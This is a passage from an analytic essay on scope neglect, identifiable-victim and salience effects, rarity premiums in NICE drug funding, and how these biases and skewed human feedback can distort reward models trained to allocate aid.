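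In the second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. On average, they rated the benefit 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59%. These averages leave out students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp, since that belief would have made preferring small camps reasonable.

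Students marked down the plane just as much in large camps that already had 93% of the water they needed as in large camps that were short of nearly all of it. This suggests they weren't worried that a scarce supply of water could start a riot in a crowded camp, or that disease would spread there again. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered both possibilities, but either worry should have led students to mark down the plane most in the large camps with the least water.

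The researchers call this reaction psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and none in sunlight. Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 feels like a major achievement, while cutting it from 99,000 to 98,000 feels trivial. If the badness of a disaster grew with the square root of the number of deaths, the first reduction would be worth about eight times as much as the second. An earlier experiment on how people perceive deaths in wars found an even flatter curve, with a power of 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers presented the same deaths as a number per day, the power rose to 0.99, and the numbing almost disappeared.

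Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, traces this pattern to the disasters people hear about. Most deadly events kill few people, and we judge a death toll by comparing it with others. Many events we know of killed between 5 and 50 people, but almost none killed between 100,005 and 100,050, so the first difference seems larger even though both are 45 deaths. His model predicts that sensitivity to death tolls varies between countries according to the disasters their people are used to. If so, developers who recruit evaluators in different countries could end up with systems that respond differently to the same numbers.

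### Why separate judgements favour small groups

People find it hard to judge whether 4,500 lives is a large or small number without a comparison. The size of the camp gives them one, because 4,500 is 41% of 11,000 people but only 1.8% of 250,000. A fixed amount of help covers a higher proportion of a smaller group, so people who judge by proportions will value it more there. Naming a village's province on the form instead of the village would shrink the percentage without changing who gets help, which is another case of partition dependence. Jenni and Loewenstein identify high proportions as the most important reason why people do more for identified victims than for statistical ones, since an identified person is a group of one and the whole group can be saved.

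Few of the rules for combining interests support this preference. The sum of welfare, the priority view, maximin and partial aggregation give no weight to the number of people whom neither programme helps, so they rank the two water programmes equally. Weighting groups by a power of their size does produce the preference. Under the square-root rule, the programme in the small camp scores almost five times as much as the one in the large camp. People who judge by proportions are in effect using such weights, though probably few have considered whether they want to.

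Side-by-side comparison weakens the preference. In Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' third experiment, 165 students imagined running a charitable foundation. They first considered three diseases on separate pages and wrote down how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. Of these students, 65% gave higher numbers for diseases that killed more people. Their medians were 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, 60,000 for one that killed 160,000, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number each time, with a median of 100.

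Then the students saw all three treatments together:

| Deaths each year | Lives saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

A majority now ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% ranked them by the share.

This matters for training because evaluators can supply many comparisons without ever comparing the two options of interest with each other. In the refugee camp experiment, students compared programmes in pairs, but the two water programmes were never paired. A reward model fitted to those comparisons would give the small-camp programme a higher score, because it did better against roads and jobs. To find out how people weigh 10,000 lives against 20,000, developers would have to show the same person both numbers at once. Even this would not fully remove the preference for the smaller camp, since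 44% of the students still chose it when asked directly.

### Paying for an outcome and judging how good it is

The evidence on birds and the evidence on lives measure different things. Willingness to pay depends on what a person has to give up as well as how good they think the outcome is. Suppose Ada believes saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times as good as saving 2,000, but she gives $25 a year to wildlife charities and would pay that amount for either. A system that treated her payment as a measure of goodness would conclude that she considers the outcomes equally good. If it averaged everyone's payments, it would also give more weight to richer people.

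Ada's budget can't explain the experiments on lives, because the participants weren't spending their own money. The students only rated how beneficial the water-purification plane would be, and the $10 million in the other experiment belonged to a foundation. Moral satisfaction from one's own sacrifice is also a weaker explanation there, although people may enjoy even an imaginary good deed.

Ratings are also limited by the scale's maximum. An evaluator who gives 6 out of 8 to saving 1,500 people can't give a rating ten times as high to saving 15,000, so ratings may level off as the numbers grow only because of that limit. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues avoided this problem in their second experiment by keeping the number of lives saved constant.

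Someone can also hold on principle that numbers don't matter. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty, so he might give both outcomes the same rating without having overlooked anything. But his view gives no reason to prefer saving 4,500 people in a small camp to saving 4,500 in a large one.

### Rising slowly, staying flat and falling

People often use the term scope neglect for three claims that need different evidence:

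- Value rises with the numbers, but less than proportionally.
- Value does not rise at all.
- Value falls as the numbers grow.

There is strong evidence that people's valuations grow less than proportionally with numbers, at least when measured by willingness to pay. A system that learned this pattern would still choose a programme that gave two units each to a million people over one that gave two units each to 400,000. It could go wrong when it had to weigh numbers against something else, such as the size of each person's gain. Suppose it raised the number of people helped to some power and multiplied the result by the gain for each person. It would then prefer Programme L to Programme S only if the power were above about 0.76. With the power of 0.32 that researchers found for war deaths, it would value S about 1.5 times as highly as L, even though L produces more total welfare, by a ratio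 of five to four. The designers could correct for this if they knew the power, but the experiment with deaths per day suggests that the power changes with the wording.

A failed scope test like the bird study's shows only that researchers couldn't detect a rise in value as numbers grew, though the study is usually cited as evidence that value doesn't rise at all. If people's valuations were flat, a system trained on them would have no reason to extend a programme from 400,000 people to a million, even if it cost only one dollar. No formula applied afterwards could correct this, because people's answers would contain no information about the numbers.

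If value fell as the numbers grew, the system could raise a programme's score by leaving people out. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews findings that compassion sometimes decreases as the number of victims rises, and Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, suggests that the problem may go beyond insensitivity to numbers. The best-known experiments that support such a decline compare a group with a single person whom respondents can picture. The refugee experiments are not evidence for it, because they varied the number of people in danger but kept the number saved the same.

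## How salience changes what people value

In the two-programme example, the press gives all 202 groups equal attention. Suppose instead that a photographer visits one of the 200 small communities, and newspapers around the world print a picture of a hungry boy who lives there. The community's size is still 2,000 people, the stake is still two units each, and the other 199 communities need help just as badly. If evaluators now want to fund the boy's community first, salience has changed their valuation.

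Salience is also different from closeness. A mother owes her son special care even when she isn't thinking about him, and many people believe they owe more to their fellow citizens than to foreigners. Seeing a photograph of a stranger doesn't create that kind of tie. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) varied closeness while keeping salience roughly constant. They showed American participants the names, ages and pictures of sick children, whom they described as either American or Russian. Out of an imaginary $5, participants offered an average of $2.94 to one American child and $2.58 to one Russian child. For groups of eight, they offered $2.80 to the American children and $2.22 to the Russian children. Some people would defend this preference as loyalty, but it is harder to defend preferring someone just because they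 happened to be photographed.

Heavy news coverage may be a sign that a disaster is severe, but an evaluator who already knows how many people need help and how much each would gain learns little more from the coverage.

### A named child and the statistics

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that the death of a particular person arouses anxiety, guilt and awe, and that most of these feelings disappear when the death is statistical. Psychologists now call it the identifiable victim effect when people give more to a described individual than to a group in the same need that is described with statistics.

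Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested this with real money. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some participants read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Others saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that their money would go to her. On average, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

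Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The lesson made giving more consistent, but only by reducing what people gave to Rokia. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story also reduced gifts. In an experiment with 159 people, the average gift was $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 when people saw both. In another experiment, people who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia less than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby", while gifts to the statistical victims hardly differed.

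Small and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct amount to give, so these results can't show whether people give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else. Developers who warned their evaluators about the effect might therefore get valuations that are more consistent but no more accurate.

Rokia's story also differs from the statistics in many ways at once. It includes a face, a name and a promise about where the money will go, and a gift can help everyone the story describes. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed nearly all of these differences. In a laboratory game, students who had kept $10 could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. They learned nothing about the person from the number, but those who drew it first gave $3.42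 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who drew it later.

They then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to help the housing charity Habitat for Humanity build a home for one of four families. People gave $2.93 out of $5 when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it said the charity would choose later. Neither version named the family. The difference was barely statistically significant, but together the experiments suggest that people care more once there is a definite person to help, even if they can't picture that person.

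### One child and eight children

Identification might matter less when there are more people to identify. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students at the Hebrew University what they would contribute towards a drug for one sick child or for eight. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels in both cases, and either all eight children would get it or none would. This kept the proportion saved constant. The students' average contributions were:

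| What students knew about the children | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47.17 | 44.11 |
| Age | 26.45 | 46.97 |
| Age and name | 73.19 | 44.74 |
| Age, name and picture | 83.90 | 43.48 |

Details made almost no difference to contributions for the group. With a picture, however, one child attracted nearly twice as much as a group of eight that included the same child, a result known as the single-victim effect. The averages are noisy, since each comes from only a few dozen students, and there is no obvious reason why learning a child's age should nearly halve contributions.

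Compassion fade is the decline in people's compassion as the number of people in need grows. In 2014 Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues reported that it may begin with the second child. They measured people's feelings through self-reports and bodily responses, and found that these feelings were associated with how people valued the lives at stake. They also found that they could reverse the decline by describing several children in a more unified way. The value people place on the same children may therefore depend partly on whether a description presents them as a unit.

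There are two main explanations for compassion fade. The first is that people can picture one person in detail but not a crowd, so the crowd arouses weaker feelings. The second is that people expect a large group's needs to overwhelm them, so they hold back their sympathy to avoid the cost of helping. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* cites an experiment that supports the second explanation, in which only people who were good at regulating their emotions felt more sympathy for one victim than for eight. If the second explanation is right, compassion fade should be weaker in training data than in donations, because an evaluator who compares two funding recommendations doesn't have to pay for either.

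### Failed replications

Majumder and colleagues also repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study, which used a similar story with 112 students. The replication included 1,835 people, about 930 of whom were in the four conditions that matched the original. Participants in the original could name any sum, while those in the replication chose a whole number of dollars from zero to five.

| Children needing treatment | Original average | Replication average |
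|---|---|---|
| One, identified | 52.96 | $2.75 |
| One, unidentified | 36.06 | $2.85 |
| Eight, identified | 29.95 | $2.72 |
| Eight, unidentified | 45.37 | $2.70 |

The replication did not find the single-victim effect. The donations were hypothetical, and the $5 limit may have hidden part of a real difference because many people offered the maximum. But in a sample this size, such a limit would more likely shrink a large effect than remove it entirely. The replication also found no sign that people value eight lives more than one. It therefore counts against the idea that an identified child has a special pull, but adds to the evidence that people neglect numbers.

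The experiment with Rokia has not replicated well either. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one attempt on the *Sympathy and callousness* page of its online atlas of replications. In that preregistered study, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman found no support for the effect. Whether the victim was identified explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only 0.3%.

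Pooling earlier studies gives a similar result. As Majumder and colleagues recount, Lee and Feeley combined 41 estimates from 22 experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. This corresponds to a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations, which means that a random person who saw an identified victim would be more generous than a random person who didn't about 53% of the time. In the original experiment with Rokia, the difference was roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Lee and Feeley found the effect for single victims but not for groups.

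Even 0.05 may be too high. Maier's team reanalysed the same studies and found signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive results. After adjusting for this, they estimated a correlation of 0.002 and found that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Västfjäll himself later co-authored three studies, with 1,508 participants in total, that found no overall effect of identification.

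The evidence on group size is less one-sided. Butts and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 41 studies found that people helped larger groups less, though it excluded studies in which people compared groups directly. A single described child may well still get somewhat more help in some settings. But designers should not assume from the first experiment with Rokia that evaluators will more than double their valuation whenever a prompt includes a name and a face.

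### Appeals seen side by side

Donors seem to respond more to numbers when they see several appeals together, like the students who ranked treatments for three diseases. *Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) describes an experiment in which people were willing to give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 when they saw both options, but about the same amount for either when they saw only one. Meier also cites experiments by Garinther and colleagues in which people who saw several appeals gave more to larger groups, whether the appeals appeared together or one after another.

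Meier tested whether this happens outside the laboratory by studying GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site that displays projects in a grid. He used software to count the people in the profile pictures of 64,024 projects in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and compared projects in the same category that had similar descriptions. Among projects with at most 12 people in the picture, most of his estimates associated each additional person with about $25 more in donations. Many estimates for the full sample showed no clear effect, but none of the 256 in the main analysis was significantly negative.

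An extra $25 is small compared with the $4,390 that the average project raised. The picture also doesn't show how many people a project will help, since a family photograph may accompany an appeal for one sick child. Donors who follow a friend's link may never see the grid, and they may give because they are close to the family rather than because of salience. Meier tried to account for this by controlling for how often people shared each project. His results can't show that donors respond adequately to numbers, but they are evidence against the idea that showing more people generally drives donors away.

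### News coverage and disaster relief

These experiments test how people respond once they are looking at a victim. Many groups never get that attention, and news coverage helps determine which ones do. In 2007 the economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg published a study of how the US government responded to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so to isolate the effect of coverage, they looked at what else was in the news at the time.

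Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster was less likely to receive US relief if it coincided with the Olympics or other major stories. Since the Olympics take up airtime but have no effect on how many people a flood leaves homeless, the researchers concluded that news coverage itself influences relief decisions. The effect applies mainly to disasters that are barely newsworthy, since a huge earthquake will make the news even during the Olympics.

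Too much attention can also waste resources. Loewenstein and Small report that blood donations rose sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001 but demand for blood did not, so blood banks had to destroy a large surplus. They also suggest that heavy giving after the Indian Ocean tsunami may have reduced donations to survivors of an earthquake in Pakistan a few months later. This is more speculative, because nobody knows what donors would have given to Pakistan without the tsunami.

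Eisensee and Strömberg found that American television was much more likely to cover earthquakes and volcanic eruptions than droughts and food shortages with similar death tolls. If officials gave more to disasters they saw on television, a model trained on their grants could learn to favour earthquakes over droughts, even without any data on news coverage. The CERF model uses the kind of emergency as one of its four inputs, so a model of that design fitted to such grants could treat the difference in attention as a difference in need.

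### Spending on species

Conservation budgets show a similar pattern. The economists Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman reported in 1996 that an animal's size, and whether people regard it as a higher form of life, explained US decisions about endangered species better than how endangered it was or how distinct it was from other species. A large mammal therefore had an advantage over a small, unusual amphibian that was closer to extinction.

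Spending is an imperfect measure of value here. Protecting a bear may cost more than protecting a salamander because bears need more land. People may also value bears more after careful reflection, in which case the higher spending would reflect a considered preference and not just how easily bears come to mind. More worryingly, officials and voters may never have thought about the salamander.

The effect of salience also depends on who is judging. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* asked 212 American students to imagine they had found $10 and could give some of it to help polar bears. Some saw a picture of one named bear, and others saw several pictures with facts about the whole population. Students who didn't consider themselves environmentalists offered less for the population than for the single bear, while environmentalists offered similar amounts for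 both. If this result holds up, a reward model could learn to favour the single bear from one group of evaluators but not from another.

### When low sensitivity to numbers meets low salience

When people are not very sensitive to numbers, the small groups they notice benefit, because a village of 2,000 seems almost as important as a province of 500,000. But people give no weight to a village they have never heard of, so small groups that are not salient lose out. Whether small groups gain or lose overall depends on how strong each effect is.

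Suppose an evaluator applies the square-root rule to the groups they notice and gives no value to the others. Both large groups are in the news, so Programme L still scores 1,414. Each small community that the evaluator notices adds about 89 to Programme S's score. If the evaluator notices all 200 communities, S wins easily, as before. If they notice only 15, L wins, but S wins with 16, so one more news story could change the decision.

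More generally, suppose that a group of n people is valued in proportion to n^a when noticed, and that its chance of being noticed is proportional to n^b. For a given gain per person, its average value is then proportional to

n^a × n^b = n^(a + b).

If a + b is less than 1, people in small groups get more weight on average than people in large ones. If it is more than 1, people in small groups get less. If it is 1, everyone gets the same weight on average, as in the plain sum of welfare.

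This average can hide very unequal treatment. Suppose a and b are both ½ and the evaluator always notices the large groups. Each small community then has about a 6% chance of being noticed, so the evaluator notices about 13 of the 200. The average score of S is 80% of L's, the same as it would be if everyone counted equally. But a gain to someone in one of those 13 communities counts almost 16 times as much as the same gain to someone in a large group, and people in the other 187 communities count for nothing. An auditor who checked only the average weight per person in large and small groups would find no bias.

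## Whether rarity justifies extra weight

Rare diseases are a good test of whether belonging to a small group is itself a reason for extra weight. A health service usually gets more health for its money by treating common diseases, so one that considered only value for money would leave many people with rare diseases untreated. England and several other countries therefore pay more for the same health gain when very few people have the disease. Researchers have asked the public whether this is right.

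### Why rare diseases cost more to treat

Suppose a company spends £500 million developing a medicine, and each course costs another £10,000 to make and deliver. Each patient gains the equivalent of five years in full health. If the price just covers these costs, it depends heavily on how many people worldwide take the medicine:

| Patients | Development cost per patient | Price per patient | Price per healthy year |
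|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | £500 | £10,500 | £2,100 |
| 50,000 | £10,000 | £20,000 | £4,000 |
| 5,000 | £100,000 | £110,000 | £22,000 |
| 500 | £1,000,000 | £1,010,000 | £202,000 |

The medicine works equally well in every row. Vargas, Goodall and colleagues (2025) add in *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences* that companies have less incentive to invest when they expect few sales, and that small trials make it hard to show that a drug works. The margin of error in a trial shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so a trial of 30 people has a margin ten times as wide as one of 3,000.

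Prices also depend on what buyers will pay. A company with the only treatment for a disease can charge more than its costs, so a health service that offers more for rare-disease medicines may pay more for medicines it would have got anyway.

Health economists compare treatments for different diseases using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies length of life by its quality. Full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0. A treatment that raises someone's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.75 for eight years gives two QALYs, as does one that adds two years in full health.

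### How NICE treats very rare diseases

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on which treatments to fund. It compares a treatment with current care by dividing the extra cost by the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained. In 2026, after a government decision, the normal limit for medicines rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. Above that range, NICE's committees need an increasingly strong case to recommend a treatment.

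For a small class of treatments that NICE calls highly specialised technologies, the limit is £100,000. It can go higher when each patient gains a great deal, because the committee then multiplies the QALYs by a weight that rises from 1 for a gain of ten QALYs to 3 for a gain of 30. In effect, the NHS can pay up to £300,000 per QALY. According to NICE's *Highly specialised technologies* (2025), a treatment must meet four criteria:

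1. The disease affects no more than one person in 50,000 in England, lasts for life and places an exceptional burden on patients and their families.
2. The treatment is an innovation for that disease, and not an existing drug with a new use.
3. No more than 300 people in England are eligible for it, and it is not a medicine tailored to one person's genes.
4. It is likely to offer substantial extra benefit, and existing care is inadequate.

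Severity explains only part of the difference in price. In ordinary appraisals of medicines, NICE multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 if the disease takes away much of the healthy life patients would otherwise have. The higher weight applies if they lose at least 95% of it, or at least 18 QALYs. For the most severe diseases, the top of the ordinary range is therefore 1.7 × £35,000, or £59,500. Highly specialised treatments get no severity weight, because NICE considers that the selection criteria already capture severity. But £100,000 and £300,000 are still about 1.7 and five times £59,500.

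### What the difference costs other patients

The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for one treatment comes from other patients' care. NICE estimates the overall effect on health as

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ value of a QALY),

where the value of a QALY is £25,000 or £35,000. Suppose 100 people have a very rare disease, and a new drug would give each of them eight QALYs at an extra cost of £800,000 a head. The cost is £100,000 per QALY, which is just within the limit. The patients gain 800 QALYs in all, and the NHS spends £80 million. At £25,000 per QALY, that money would have given other patients 3,200 QALYs, so the net effect is a loss of 2,400. At £35,000 per QALY, the net loss is about 1,490.

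Nobody knows how this loss is spread. A loss of 3,200 QALYs could mean that 160 people each lose 20 healthy years, or that nearly 1.2 million people each lose one healthy day. A supporter of partial aggregation would care a lot about which is true, because a lost day is probably too small to count against a gain of eight years. The estimate is also rough, since NICE acknowledges that it lacks complete information about what other NHS programmes cost and achieve. If those programmes produce a QALY for less than £25,000, the loss is larger.

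NICE accepts that the programme reduces the population's health overall. It argues that maximising health can produce inequitable results, and that neither fair access nor total health should have absolute priority.

### What the public thinks

Orphan drugs are medicines for rare diseases. In *Societal views on orphan drugs*, Desser, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2010) asked 1,547 Norwegians aged 40 to 67 whether to fund treatment for a rare disease or a common one. In *Societal Preferences for Funding Orphan Drugs in the United Kingdom*, Bourke, Plumpton and Hughes gave 3,950 British adults a similar choice, with the option of dividing the money equally.

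| Country | Cost of treating the rare disease | Favoured rare | Favoured common | Indifferent or equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Same as the common disease | 11% | About 24% | 65% |
| Norway | Four times as much | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| UK | Same as the common disease | 32% | 14% | 54% |

The British respondents were more sympathetic to the rare disease, though their support fell to 23% when its treatment cost ten times as much. Their answers also depended on whether they could see who would lose. When asked to weigh treating rare diseases against keeping waiting lists from growing, 43% gave priority to the waiting lists and 34% to the patients with rare diseases.

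People sound much more supportive of treating rare diseases when they don't have to choose. The Norwegians gave an average of 4.5 out of 5 to the statement that patients with rare diseases should have a right to treatment even if it is more expensive, and 3.9 to the statement that resources should go where they produce the greatest health benefits. In *Engaging the Canadian public on reimbursement decision-making for drugs for rare diseases*, 79% of 1,631 Canadians supported equal access to these drugs across the country. Someone can support equal access and still not want to pay more per QALY for a rare disease than for a common one.

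People are generally more willing to prioritise patients because their disease is severe or lacks alternative treatments than because it is rare. In *Societal views on NICE, cancer drugs fund and value-based pricing criteria* (Linley and Hughes, 2013), 4,118 adults in Great Britain divided fixed funds between groups of patients. They favoured severe diseases, unmet needs and innovative drugs with substantial benefits, but did not support special funding for rare diseases. In *Community views on factors affecting medicines resource allocation* (2018), 3,080 Australian adults ranked 12 criteria for funding medicines. Of these adults, 39% ranked severity first, 9% chose a lack of alternatives and under 2% chose rarity.

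*Valuation of Treatments for Rare Diseases* (Dabbous, Chachoua and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 38 publications and also found that people don't value rarity for its own sake. Of 27 studies that examined severity, 19 found that people gave priority to the more severely ill for the same health benefit. Dabbous works for Novartis Gene Therapies, which has an interest in high prices for rare-disease treatments, so the finding about rarity is more credible than if it had favoured the company.

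The pattern has exceptions. In a 2019 British choice experiment included in the review, respondents were less likely to treat a group the worse its outlook was. Vargas and colleagues asked 1,099 Australians to choose between pairs of drugs for a rare disease. Respondents favored longer survival, better daily functioning and strong evidence, but whether other treatments existed had no significant effect on their choices. Every drug was for a rare disease, so the experiment can't show whether people value rarity itself.

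### The arguments for a premium

Suppose Ada and Ben have equally severe diseases with no other treatment. Ada's disease has 200 patients in England and Ben's has 20,000. Each needs a new drug that costs £800,000 and gives eight QALYs, which is £100,000 per QALY. If the other criteria are met, Ada's drug is within the £100,000 limit for very rare diseases, while Ben's is far above the £59,500 limit for severe common diseases. Anyone who defends extra weight for rarity has to explain why Ada should get her drug and Ben shouldn't.

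Perhaps everyone who is ill deserves a fair chance of treatment. A single limit would give neither Ada nor Ben any chance, but the NHS could set money aside for both diseases and hold a lottery. Treating everyone with Ada's disease would cost £160 million, compared with £16 billion for Ben's. This makes an exception for Ada easier to afford, and NICE restricts the programme to small populations for a similar reason, but it doesn't give Ada a stronger claim than Ben. The savings are also less secure than they look, because NICE doesn't cap the number of treatments that can enter the programme.

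According to the argument from non-abandonment, a decent society doesn't leave a seriously ill person with nothing, and refusing the only drug for Ada's disease would do that. Many people share the first premise. Dabbous and colleagues found evidence that the public likes to spread resources so that no patient goes without treatment. But refusing Ben's drug would abandon him too. The argument supports extra weight for people without alternatives, however many there are. It applies equally to any patient who loses their only effective treatment when the NHS moves money to Ada's drug.

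Some argue that rarity deserves extra weight because it is a form of bad luck, but this doesn't seem to justify favouring Ada over Ben. Ada was unlucky to fall ill, and unlucky again that her disease is rare, since companies would have had more reason to look for a cheap treatment if it were common. If society should compensate people for bad luck that isn't their fault, she seems to have two claims. But Ben was also unlucky twice, because he fell ill and researchers found only an expensive treatment for his disease. The two are equally badly off, so they get equal weight under the priority view. It is hard to see why Ada should be compensated more because companies had little reason to look for a cheap treatment than Ben should be because researchers failed to find one.

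The argument from research is more promising, and it doesn't require Ada's health to matter more than Ben's. It has three premises:

1. Companies develop medicines only if they expect to recover their costs.
2. The ordinary limit is too low for them to recover the cost of medicines for very rare diseases.
3. A higher limit would lead them to develop more of these medicines.

Someone who simply adds up QALYs could accept a premium on these grounds if the new medicines did enough good. In the example of the £500 million medicine, five QALYs at £35,000 each would allow a price of £175,000, so the company would need about 3,030 patients to break even. At £100,000 per QALY, it would need about 1,020. If every country paid the same, the premium would lead to new medicines for diseases with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 treatable patients. With more patients, the company would develop the drug anyway,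 and with fewer, it still wouldn't. England has less than 1% of the world's population, so its own premium probably has little effect on what companies develop.

Governments can also pay for research directly. In *General public's understanding of rare diseases*, a survey of 11,019 people in Japan, 56% ranked rare diseases above common ones for government research funding. Grants can support research without committing the health service to a high price for every successful drug, though officials have to guess which projects will work.

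NICE says its limit is higher because it is difficult to create medicines and gather evidence for very small populations. Its criteria fit this reason better than the idea that rarity has moral weight. Ada couldn't get the higher limit for an old drug with a new use, even if it helped her just as much, because repurposing an old drug requires less incentive. She also couldn't get it for a medicine tailored to her genes alone, even though one person is the smallest possible group.

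### Equal concern and the people who pay

The case against a rarity premium is that a year of healthy life matters equally whoever lives it. The number of other people with Ada's disease doesn't change how the disease affects her, so its rarity can't make her health more important than Ben's.

Suppose doctors discover that 10,000 other people in England already have Ada's disease. Her symptoms and prospects haven't changed, but she would lose any extra weight that depended on her disease being rare. Patients with a common disease could likewise gain extra weight if geneticists divided it into many rare ones. NICE limits this problem by refusing to count a genetic subtype as a separate disease unless the distinction is clinically meaningful, though people can still disagree about which distinctions are meaningful.

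The patients who lose out when a health service pays the premium are also hard to identify. Ada's doctors know her name, but nobody will ever know whose operation came later because the NHS bought her drug. A University of Oslo research project covers both this loss and the complaint that patients with rare diseases shouldn't have less right to treatment than others. The complaint is justified if a health service ignores these patients or sets a lower price limit for them. It is weaker if the limit is the same for everyone, because Ada then has the same right as Ben to treatment at a given price. Severity, lack of alternatives and the effect on research can all justify spending more on many rare diseases, but once a health service has taken them into account, rarity is not a further reason to spend more.

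### Moral weight and uncertain evidence

Studies of small groups also often include fewer people, which makes their estimates less precise, and extra moral weight would not fix this. Suppose a programme raises welfare by an average of 2 units in both a large and a small group, with a standard deviation of 4 between individuals. If a study of 2,500 people in the large group and a study of 25 people in the small group both find an average gain of 2, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.8 to 2.2 for the large group and about 0.4 to 3.6 for the small one.

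A cautious fund might use the lower end of each interval. It would then count 0.4 units for each person in the small group and 1.8 for each person in the large one, even though its best estimate of the gain is the same for both. This would in effect penalise people for belonging to a small group. Tripling the weight of the small group's welfare would be a poor remedy, because the programme might not help them at all, and the extra weight would remain even after a better study had settled whether it does.

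Weak evidence can be a good reason to change the estimate itself. Suppose the average gains from similar programmes cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Combining this background knowledge with the two studies in the standard way gives estimates of about 1.6 for the small group and 2.0 for the large one. If similar programmes typically gave gains of around 3, the small group's estimate would instead rise to about 2.4. In both cases the fund changes its estimate of how much people will gain but still gives each unit of gain the same moral weight.

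NICE has separate rules for weight and uncertainty. Committees can accept less certain evidence for rare diseases when good evidence is hard to get, whether or not the £100,000 limit applies. They can also recommend that the NHS use a promising medicine for a limited period, normally with a plan to collect the missing data within five years. Better measurement of this kind helps small groups without taking a position on how much their members' welfare matters. (Sparse feedback from minorities creates a similar problem when developers train a system on people's judgements.)

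Evaluators may confuse how much a group should count with how certain the evidence about it is. In Vargas and colleagues' experiment, strong evidence that a drug worked influenced choices more than an extra year of survival did. A system that learned from choices like these could value small groups less if the evidence about them was usually weaker. A system that learned from NICE's decisions could instead value small groups too much. It might infer that a unit of health is worth about three or four times as much in a group of 300 and give the same extra weight to small communities that need grain, even though supplying them doesn't require developing a new kind of grain.

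## What pooled human feedback does to minority preferences

Suppose the relief adviser's evaluators are the 1.4 million people whom the two programmes could help, and each prefers the programme that would help them. Nobody misreads the numbers or favours a village because it was in the news. One million, about 71%, pick Programme L, and 400,000 pick Programme S. Developers turn choices like these into a recommendation in several steps, and the 400,000 can lose influence at each step.

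### Who gives the feedback

Developers can't ask everyone, so they take a sample. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 286 from the small communities. But if people in those communities were half as likely to take part, perhaps because fewer of them had a phone, their share of the sample would fall from 29% to 17%.

A skewed sample does the most harm when the underrepresented people have the most at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Suppose 80% of customers each lose one unit of welfare from the extra text, and the other 20% each gain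 20 units because they learn how to afford college. Mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 3.2 units, even though four out of five customers vote against it.

The grant might still lose with a more representative sample of evaluators. If low-income students made up 40% of them, it would lose 60 to 40.

### What a comparison leaves out

The grant loses because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. If Programme S gave each person in the small communities five units instead of two, its total would rise to 2,000,000, twice that of L. The same 400,000 people would still pick S and the same million would still pick L, so the data would not change.

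Some information about stakes gets through if people occasionally choose against their own interest, and do so less often when more is at stake. Suppose someone who would gain g units from their own programme picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^−g). People in the large groups, who would gain one unit, then pick L 73% of the time. The results depend on what S offers:

| Gain from S for each person | How often they pick S | L's share of all choices |
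|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 52.2% |

L keeps its majority no matter how much people in the small communities would gain from S, because the most they can do is pick S every time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that reward learning does recover it if, roughly speaking, people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option. That condition fails in the relief example, where L gives many people a small gain and S gives fewer people a larger one.

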